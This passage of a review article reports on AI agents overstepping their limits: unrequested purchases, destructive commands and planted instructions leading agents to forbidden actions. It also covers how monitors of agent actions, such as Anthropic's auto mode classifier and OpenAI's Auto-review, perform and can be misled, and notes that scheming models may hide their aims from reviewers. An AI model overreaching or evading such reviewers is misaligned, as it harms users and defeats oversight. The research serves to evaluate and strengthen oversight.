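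OpenAI's results in the same test show more about what a reviewer can add. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both agents, without the protections the companies build into theirs.

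The 720 attempts were repeated runs of 72 scenarios, so they are not 720 separate tests. If runs of the same scenario mostly end the same way, the result is effectively 0 out of 72, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4 percent on new scenarios of the same kind. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

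### What later independent tests found

Two research groups have since tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which actions a safeguard would allow if the agent tried them, whether or not it ever does. They took 97 ordinary tasks from a benchmark of office work, banking and travel, and generated actions that each task didn't need. One task is to raise a rent payment to a new amount. The agent needs to change the rent order but doesn't need to redirect another payment to a stranger, although both actions use the same tool.

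The researchers weighted each unneeded action by how much harm it could do, from 1 for harmlessly viewing something to 27 for making an irreversible payment. Auto mode would have allowed 30 percent of the unneeded actions by weight, and four research systems would have allowed between 8 and 13 percent. A crude rule that permits any use of the tools a task requires would have allowed 36 percent. Auto mode would also have allowed everything the attacker needed in 74 of 581 attacks, compared with 16 to 46 of 609 for the other systems.

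In return, auto mode refused only 1.3 to 2.5 percent of a set of legitimate actions, while the others refused 5 to 40 percent. It lowered the share of tasks completed from 92.4 to 89.0 percent. The threshold seems to have been set for convenience, but the trade-off was avoidable. Progent, a research system in which a model writes a list of permitted actions for each task and updates it along the way, left about a third as much open as auto mode and in one configuration completed as many tasks as an agent with no safeguard.

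This evidence has limits. Anthropic built auto mode to stop dangerous actions in coding, not to limit an agent to the minimum needed for a task such as a bank transfer. Sharma and colleagues could test it only on actions the agent proposed, and about 73 percent of their labels come from their own construction rules rather than the benchmark's checks. They also tested what the safeguard would permit, but an attack it permits succeeds only if the agent complies.

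In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents caused harm. Of 682 tasks in which an ordinary request can end in damage, 14.8 percent ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7 percent with no approval step. The two agents ran in different software, so auto mode's reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

Wu and colleagues' second test uses commands that don't reveal what they do. For example, `make clean && make` runs instructions in a project file, so it may remove only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. They built 102 tasks in which a tool did something destructive, and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

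| What approves the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A reviewer model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also shown what the command did | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer in the third row prevents a good deal of harm, but only by treating nearly everything as suspicious, which would make it exhausting to work with. A reviewer needs information to tell the dangerous tasks from their twins. In the system Wu and colleagues propose, the software takes a snapshot, runs the command with the network switched off and reports to the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the software restores the snapshot. A trial run might have exposed the September deletion before it became permanent, provided the snapshot covered the live files. Restoring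 a snapshot can't undo effects outside it, such as a message already sent.

Wu and colleagues tested their own system against a rival, partly on a benchmark they had extended, and ran each task once. They also replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the 62.7 percent harm rate on the second test reflects the design of auto mode more than the product people use. The comparison with their own reviewer is more reliable, because they also ran that reviewer inside Claude Code with the same two models. With their reviewer, the harm rate on the second test fell to 6.9 percent.

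### What the companies say their reviewers can't do

OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security. It had people and AI systems attack the reviewer, and they found cases where they could mislead it into approving commands. In April, OpenAI said it was working on fixes but did not expect a reviewer of this kind ever to give certainty. It also warns against relying on the reviewer to stop scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims, because a scheming model's requests may look harmless.

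Anthropic likewise says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode's 17 percent miss rate a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. By August, it reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested, but the manual reviewers in those tests were typical users and paid testers. A programmer who reads each command and would catch more than 83 percent of the overreach is still better off with permission prompts.

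## Experiments on people approving AI agents' actions

Whether permission prompts are safer than an automated reviewer depends on how many bad actions people refuse when prompted. Several recent experiments measured this or something close to it. The largest is the basis for the claim that auto mode does at least as well as manual review.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so none of the code was their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

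The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. If everyone had answered as they did in the experiment, the possible ways of combining the two would have given these results:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
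|---|---|---|
| The tester decides | 143 | 13.6% |
| The classifier decides | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can stop a command | 943 | 89.6% |
| The classifier flags commands, and the tester decides on those | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding the tester to the classifier raises the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. The share stopped rises by 0.6 percentage points, or one more command for every 175 dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, people would have to read about 175,000 actions to stop one more. At ten seconds each, this would take nearly 490 hours.

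In the last row, the classifier adds nothing because the testers approve most of what it flags. This result is probably too pessimistic, since a warning should make people look more carefully. But it shows the risk of a company using a good classifier only to decide which cases to send to a tired person.

The testers also did worst on the commands the classifier missed. They refused 14.6 percent of the commands it blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands the classifier missed were probably the less obvious ones, which the testers were also more likely to miss.

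Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers tire, although the decline may be exaggerated. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random.

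### Which way the study's limits push

Anthropic sells auto mode, which won the comparison, and published the result in the post that made auto mode the default. Because Anthropic recorded the testers' answers, the problem is more likely to be in its choice of test. The test used "clearly dangerous" commands, which a classifier handles well. Auto mode did far worse on the tasks that Ji and colleagues built around doubtful consent, where users have the advantage of knowing what they meant. The choice of commands therefore probably favors the classifier, but it should have helped the testers too, which makes their 13.6 percent harder to excuse.

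On the other hand, because the setting was artificial, the testers probably caught fewer destructive commands than programmers would when working in their own folders, though the experiment can't show how many fewer. The testers had no files to lose, and a person who thinks a test environment is disposable may reasonably approve a destructive command. They were also paid to complete a coding task, and each refusal would have slowed them down.

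Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. It may equally have made them hurry, if they thought the evaluation was about their coding. The dangerous command replaced an ordinary one, so it may have looked out of place next to what the agent was doing. That would have made it easier to spot and raised both the testers' rate and the classifier's.

It is unclear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, according to Willison's description of the chart. If many of them could not read a shell command, the result is weak evidence about programmers. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a dozen or so, the classifier's 89 percent would depend heavily on one or two of them, and the 1,053 sessions would make that figure look more precise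 than it is.

The most important omission is the false alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the same sessions. The 0.4 percent false alarm rate it gives elsewhere comes from its own employees' sessions, in a setting the classifier was built for. In daily use, people refuse about 3 percent of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about that often, refusing 5 percent of dangerous commands late in a session would be only slightly better than refusing at random.

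The finding that the classifier caught far more than the average tester holds despite these limits, because stakes and expertise would have to raise the human rate more than sixfold to close the gap. The limits matter much more for the 0.6 points that a person adds. If a careful programmer caught half of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the total caught would rise from 937 to 995. The experiment can't rule this out, because none of its testers had a reason to be careful.

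### Three ways to supervise an assistant

The commands in that study were meant to be dangerous regardless of the user, but many of the actions people must judge are milder, such as an unrequested purchase or message. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant tried 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the user's requests and 7 were overreach. For example, it might book the airport ride the user wanted and then try to buy a $25 lounge pass.

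The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and asked the person about the rest. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. For this group, all other actions ran automatically.

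| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules let the most overreach through. Most of their rules left the decision for later, with 114 of the 140 set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133 (67 percent). The "allow" rules let only 15 overreach actions run, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

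Across all rules, 148 of the group's 245 overreach actions went through (60 percent), compared with 40 percent among people who approved everything by hand. The 67 percent therefore can't be high mainly because the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw no prompts. Yan's data can't show why the group let more through. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, and the ratings did not differ reliably, so the group with the weakest protection was unaware that it was less protected.

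The drawback of "ask" is clearest for reading private information. Both actions of this kind were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything legitimate. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up, so keeping the choice open was sensible, but people don't always decide as they expected to. Before the task, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those they approved it.

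The sample is small, and Yan changed the recruitment partway through. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group, which had fallen behind. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and may differ from people who signed up earlier, so Yan repeated the analysis on the 94 people from the first round. Among them, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The late recruits therefore did not create the result, although the first-round figure depends on only 16 people in the rules group. The difference between rules and model screening is less certain, because it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

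### When people overrule a correct warning

The screening model in Yan's second group flagged all seven overreach actions, which auto mode's classifier often fails to do on ambiguous tasks. Participants approved 142 of the 308 resulting prompts (46 percent). They had been told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so each prompt was a mild warning. Even so, they refused no more often than the people who were prompted for every action.

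It would be easy to conclude that the software should have blocked whatever it flagged. But the model also flagged 3 of the 11 actions the user had asked for: moving an advertising email to the trash, deleting a duplicate itinerary, and booking the ride to the airport at six in the morning. Compare the two arrangements for one average user:

| | Overreach stopped, out of 7 | Requested actions completed, out of 11 |
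|---|---|---|
| Software blocks everything it flags | 7 | 8 |
| Person decides on everything it flags | 3.8 | 10.7 |

The person approves about 2.7 useful actions that would otherwise be blocked and about 3.2 that nobody asked for. Most travellers would accept this, since the useful actions include the ride to the airport and the unwanted ones include $12 of travel insurance. They might not if the unwanted actions included permanently deleting a work record, which was also on the list and which 36 percent of this group approved.

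Those approvals were not necessarily mistakes. Yan labelled any action that the assigned task didn't require "overreach", and participants never saw the label. It covered calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 98 of the 109 people asked across the three groups approved. It is hard to say they were wrong, since many people would be glad to have an assistant check. If the airport call is excluded, people who decided on every action by hand blocked 68 percent of the overreach instead of 60 percent. The least popular action was posting publicly that the user was travelling, which 21 percent of the same group approved, and some of them may have wanted even that.

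A better test would compare each approval with what the person wanted, and Yan partly did this. Outcomes matched participants' earlier stated preferences about 75 percent of the time when they approved everything and 74 percent when a model screened first. The designs differ much less on this measure than on overreach. But the earlier preferences came from only two questions per category, and people may have good reasons to change their minds when they see the price. The study therefore measures fairly well how often people let an agent exceed its instructions, but less well how often they regret it.

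### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports results from a browser game about approving a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The data cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them.

The sample is very large but uncontrolled. Players chose to take part, many probably came from a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News, and one person could play many times and remember the traps. A wrong answer froze the game for a couple of seconds. The average play involved only about ten decisions, so the 35 percent of players who caught every threat had usually faced just three or four threats. Some did so by refusing nearly everything. Only 21 percent of all players caught every threat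 while blocking at most one in five safe commands, and 7 percent approved every prompt.

Comparisons between commands are more useful than the average, since the same kind of player saw them all under the same conditions.

| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | 33.4% |
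| Reading files beyond the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 65 percent of them approved. The command normally measures a program's size, but it runs whatever script the project has defined under that name. In the game, the log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside address. Players missed three threats disguised this way 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other threats that sent data out or ran outside code. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in auto mode, which allowed harmful commands whose names gave no sign of what they did. People can also open the script to check it, but these players were under time pressure and already had the evidence on screen.

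Players also refused a lot of harmless work. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45 percent of the time, although it was meant as a routine deletion of old build files. Refusing is reasonable when the player can't see what is in the folder, and the game's author accepts that several prompts were ambiguous for this reason.

### How much does rarity explain?

Players of the game caught 66 percent of threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The gap is wider for the game's obviously destructive commands, 88 percent of which players caught. These seem the fairest comparison because Anthropic described its commands as clearly dangerous.

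The rarity of threats may explain only part of the gap between the game's players and Anthropic's testers. Threats made up a third of the commands in the game, while each tester saw one in a whole session. In the laboratory searches described earlier, untrained people missed about 40 percent of rare targets. If rarity lowered the players' detection rate from 88 percent to 60 percent, they would still be 46 points ahead of the testers. The laboratory work may understate the effect for the rarest targets, but one bad prompt in a long coding session is not far outside the range it covered.

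Yan's experiment was a small randomised test of whether people block overreach more often when it is more frequent. For people asked to approve every action, 7 of 18 prompts (39 percent) were overreach. For people whose prompts a model had screened first, 7 of 10 (70 percent) were. If frequency had a strong influence in this range, the second group should have blocked more, but they blocked slightly less. The experiment does not show what happens when the rate drops to one percent.

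The other large difference is whether people thought that finding threats was their job. Players of the game knew from the start that it was. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case in *Are You Sure?*, where 303 people used an AI agent to help with everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or answering email. An attacker had compromised the agent in every task, yet only 8.6 percent of the people who saw just a general disclaimer at the start later reported noticing anything odd.

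| Study | How common the harmful cases were | What people thought they were doing | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev | About a third of commands | Catching threats | 66% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | Supervising a new assistant | 60% |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | Coding | 14% |
| Li and colleagues, disclaimer only | Every task | Getting a task done | 9% noticed something |

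The results in the last column aren't directly comparable. Noticing something odd in a questionnaire is easier than refusing a command, and Li and colleagues' attacks were designed to be hard to see, while Anthropic's commands were not. The four studies differ in so many ways that the table can't settle what caused the gap. It is consistent with the view that the rarity of threats explains part of the gap and that having another job to do explains at least as much. To help separate the two effects, researchers could run the game with threats at 2 percent instead of 34, and run a second version in which the prompts interrupt players while they fix a bug.

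Li and colleagues also tested warnings. When a reminder accompanied every answer from the agent, 20 percent of participants noticed something wrong. When an alert about a suspicious output interrupted participants and required them to acknowledge it, 25 percent did. That is roughly three times the rate without a warning, but three quarters of participants still noticed nothing. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes for these conditions. People with advanced technical skills noticed problems slightly less often than others, but the groups were small enough for chance to explain the difference.

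### Showing reviewers what an action would do

If people miss harm partly because the approval prompt doesn't show it, a better prompt should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this on requests that look harmless by themselves. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send that. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it would break their rule.

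Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, 960 in all, and half of the requests were unsafe. Each person used one of four prompts. The first gave a short description, and the second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them, for example by saying that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows.

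| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Summarising them was associated with a further drop of about 8 points in unsafe approvals, but after adjustment the plausible range ran from a 20-point drop to a 4-point rise, so the summary may have made no difference. It didn't help with requests whose danger depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each of the fuller prompts.

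Compared with the short description, the summary stopped 37 more unsafe requests out of 120, but it also stopped 7 more legitimate ones out of 120 and took longer to read. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. It is when they make up half of the total. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would mean refusing about 190 more harmless requests and spending around 15 extra hours reading for each additional harmful request stopped. In the filtered queue from the earlier example, where 1 request in 92 is harmful, it would take about 17 harmless refusals and less than an hour and a half. These figures are rough because the rates would surely shift as harm became rarer, but the case for filtering requests before asking a person is strong even if the exact numbers differ.

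Hossain and colleagues also connected the software that produces the summaries to the agent, so that it could block actions itself. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions, one agent carried out the forbidden action 52 times out of 120 without this block and 6 times with it. The number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 of 120. This was a different test from the one with volunteers, so the 5 percent of runs in which the action got through isn't directly comparable with the 24 percent that people approved. The result does raise the question of why a person should be asked at all once the software has determined that an action breaks the user's rule. Hossain and colleagues would ask people only when the software can't determine this.

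A clearer display may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people with the ordinary display missed small errors that spoiled the result. One participant, who had added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, believed a log that listed three items in the cart when the agent had added only two. The researchers then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A study of 12 people is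 too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, so the display may help a little. The rise in confidence is a concern for any prompt that reassures people by listing sensible steps.

### Confidence and the effect of a recent failure

People also have trouble judging how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the tests missed, in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

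Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they had rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. These coding mistakes were less serious than a deleted database, and participants had to repair them as well as spot them. But the task is close to what a programmer does when auto mode leaves file edits to be checked afterwards.

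Skill helped here, unlike in Li and colleagues' study. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants already used AI agents made no difference. Programming knowledge helps people spot mistakes in a program, but noticing that an assistant is acting against its user may depend on a general suspicion that technical courses don't teach.

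A manager could not use reviewers' confidence to tell which reviews to trust, but time spent was a better sign. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect, so a company that rewarded slow reviews might get slower reviews without getting better ones.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of this drop means little because the numbers are small and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. If the pattern holds, the planted errors that regulators recommend would have to come often to keep reviewers alert.

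After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because every participant got the results and so there was no comparison group.

### Watching an agent and checking it midway

The experiments so far mostly asked people about one finished step, but people can also watch an agent as it works and intervene when something looks wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent that operated web pages containing manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or items slipped into the shopping cart. Supervision seemed to work, since people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising the agent.

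People supervising an agent often avoided manipulative designs without recognising them. Many ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than people who browsed alone, with 66 percent saying they had noticed none in a given task, compared with 59 percent. Several said they looked only at the item the agent had chosen. Ending the task at the first surprise can prevent an unwanted subscription, but it also means that little gets done, and people will stop doing it if the agent's surprises are mostly harmless.

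In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model to choose when an agent should pause for confirmation during a task of 8 to 16 steps. In an experiment with 48 people, these pauses cut the average time by 13.5 percent, or about 36 seconds, compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Each check was also quicker because people had only the latest steps to consider.

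The benefit depended on when the agent went wrong. Pausing midway cut the time by about 29 percent for early errors but increased it by 4.5 percent for late ones, because people had stopped to approve work that was fine. The model counts only time, and it assumes that people find every error when they check. Anthropic's testers and the missed silent defects suggest that they don't. If people miss some errors at each check, a midway pause still gives them an extra chance to find them, but it also adds a prompt when people may already get too many in a day.

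None of these experiments tested approval prompts that had real consequences, appeared only before irreversible steps, and were rare enough for people to take seriously. Anthropic came closest to testing rare danger, but the testers who saw the dangerous prompt had already answered dozens of harmless ones.

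## Experiments and trials in courts, welfare and other fields

Courts, welfare agencies and employers used software to score people long before coding agents existed, and a person usually had the final say. Researchers have therefore had more time to study whether that person improves on the software, and some could follow real decisions about defendants and families. The software was mostly simple by today's standards, often a formula that combined a few facts about someone's past, so these studies are better evidence about how people treat a machine's advice than about how good the advice is now.

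### People with AI against the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

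The study used Hedges' g to compare results across very different tasks. This measure is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
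| The better one, on tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better one, on tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better one, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. An experiment without an AI-only condition would show only the first result.

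Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with earlier experiments that used the same screen and participant pool for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73 percent. People identifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

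Results varied widely around the average, and the comparison is slightly biased against the pair, since whichever of the person or the AI did better alone may have done so partly by luck. In more than 95 percent of the setups, the AI made a suggestion and the person took the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements, such as one in which either can stop an action. Most of the experiments also measured overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including beside a more accurate AI if the person prevents a few very serious errors. That is the usual argument for having people review dangerous actions, and the meta-analysis doesn't test it.

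### Feedback and confidence

Later work has looked for conditions in which the combination does better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included experiments that told participants whether they were right. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the outcomes.

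Experiments with this feedback averaged a g of +0.12 against the better of the two, and those without it averaged −0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when people also got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. A plausible reason is that explanations make even wrong answers more persuasive until people have seen the AI fail.

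None of the papers deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. The gain of 0.30 is based on 24 comparisons and could be due to chance. Feedback may also work differently when harm is rare, because it made people more reluctant to report a target in the laboratory searches that Caruso and colleagues pooled.

People also seem to make better decisions when an AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was more informative, people using it more often beat both their own unaided score and the AI's. The effect was modest, with a 0.1 increase in the usual measure of that separation,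 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, going with about 2 percentage points more accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no difference on average, perhaps because in many experiments it was not very informative.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) applies this literature to overseeing AI. It describes over-reliance as often being a sensible way to save effort, since checking takes work and the AI is usually right. Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. The EDPS suggests the same measure, which works only if someone has time to judge each case twice.

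### Being able to adjust makes people trust the system

Letting people change an algorithm's output also makes more of them willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high school students ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Thirty-two percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

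A later experiment with 816 people varied how much they could adjust a model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them, 47 percent chose to use the model, compared with 68 percent when they could adjust by up to 2 percentiles and 71 percent when the limit was 5 or 10. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so people can't have valued the option mainly as a way to fix the model's mistakes. Their forecasts improved because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than they were.

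More freedom to change a model's forecasts didn't always help. In a task about airline passengers, some participants could change any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. They chose the model about as often as people who could make only small changes, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't change the model's forecasts at all.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reused the maths test with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants chose whether to receive a forecast from the model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. One group had to submit the forecast unchanged, and the other could adjust it. Being able to adjust the forecast raised the share choosing the model from 66 to 73 percent, and raised participants' confidence in the predictions they submitted from 41 to 48 out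 of 100. The average error also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

The loss of 0.6 percentiles is small. The pattern of corrections is more troubling, because people adjusted 64 percent of the forecasts with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those that were badly wrong, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". But the participants probably could not have succeeded, because they had the same nine facts as the model and could not tell a student who did far better than those facts suggested from others with the same profile. The experiment is better evidence that a right to override helps little without extra information than that people use it carelessly.

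The two experiments reached different results on accuracy because they compared adjustment with different alternatives. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could reject the model and often did, so anything that kept them using it helped. Sele and Chugunova's participants got a forecast of the same quality either way, so their changes could affect accuracy only by making that forecast better or worse.

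The same distinction applies to safety settings. Letting developers adjust a filter within narrow limits may prevent harm if they would otherwise switch it off. If they would keep it on anyway, adjustments help only when the developer has relevant information that the filter doesn't use. In both cases, users are likely to feel better about a setting they can adjust, and a slider that hardly does anything might please them as much as one that works. A company therefore can't treat their satisfaction as a sign that they have chosen a good setting.

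### Risk scores in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested an algorithm in hearings where a court officer decides, shortly after an arrest, whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, officers in a randomly chosen half of these hearings received scores from the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation they could ignore. The assessment is a formula based on age, the current charge and criminal history.

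*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the recommendations changed decisions somewhat. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent were released on a signature when the officer had the recommendation and 58 percent when the officer did not. But outcomes didn't change. New criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the scores and 27 percent without, and the trial found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

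They think the likely reasons are that the scores separated risky people from safe ones poorly and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if required to post bail, so even a perfect score and a perfect judge could have changed the outcome only for those defendants.

A separate analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to assess whether the judge overrode the scores well. Nobody learns whether a person required to post bail would have behaved without it, so unnecessary bail can't be counted directly. But because people were assigned at random, the share who would have behaved if released is about the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge correctly releases three more people per hundred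 in one half, that half must therefore have about three fewer cases of unnecessary bail per hundred.

The judge went against the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where it was shown, or about a quarter. Most of these overrides were lenient. The judge rejected 162 of 335 recommendations to demand bail, but only 70 of 613 recommendations to release. The overall error rate was the same with the recommendations as without them, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the overrides were reliably right. However, the same judge decided both sets of cases and may have applied lessons from the cases with recommendations to those without, which would hide part of any effect.

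The trial is still some evidence for human discretion. The formula alone would probably have done worse, because it would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The formula decided no hearings alone, so the analysis can only put limits on how it would have performed. Within those limits, the judge does better if one unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one missed rearrest. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better.

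### Other evidence on overriding scores

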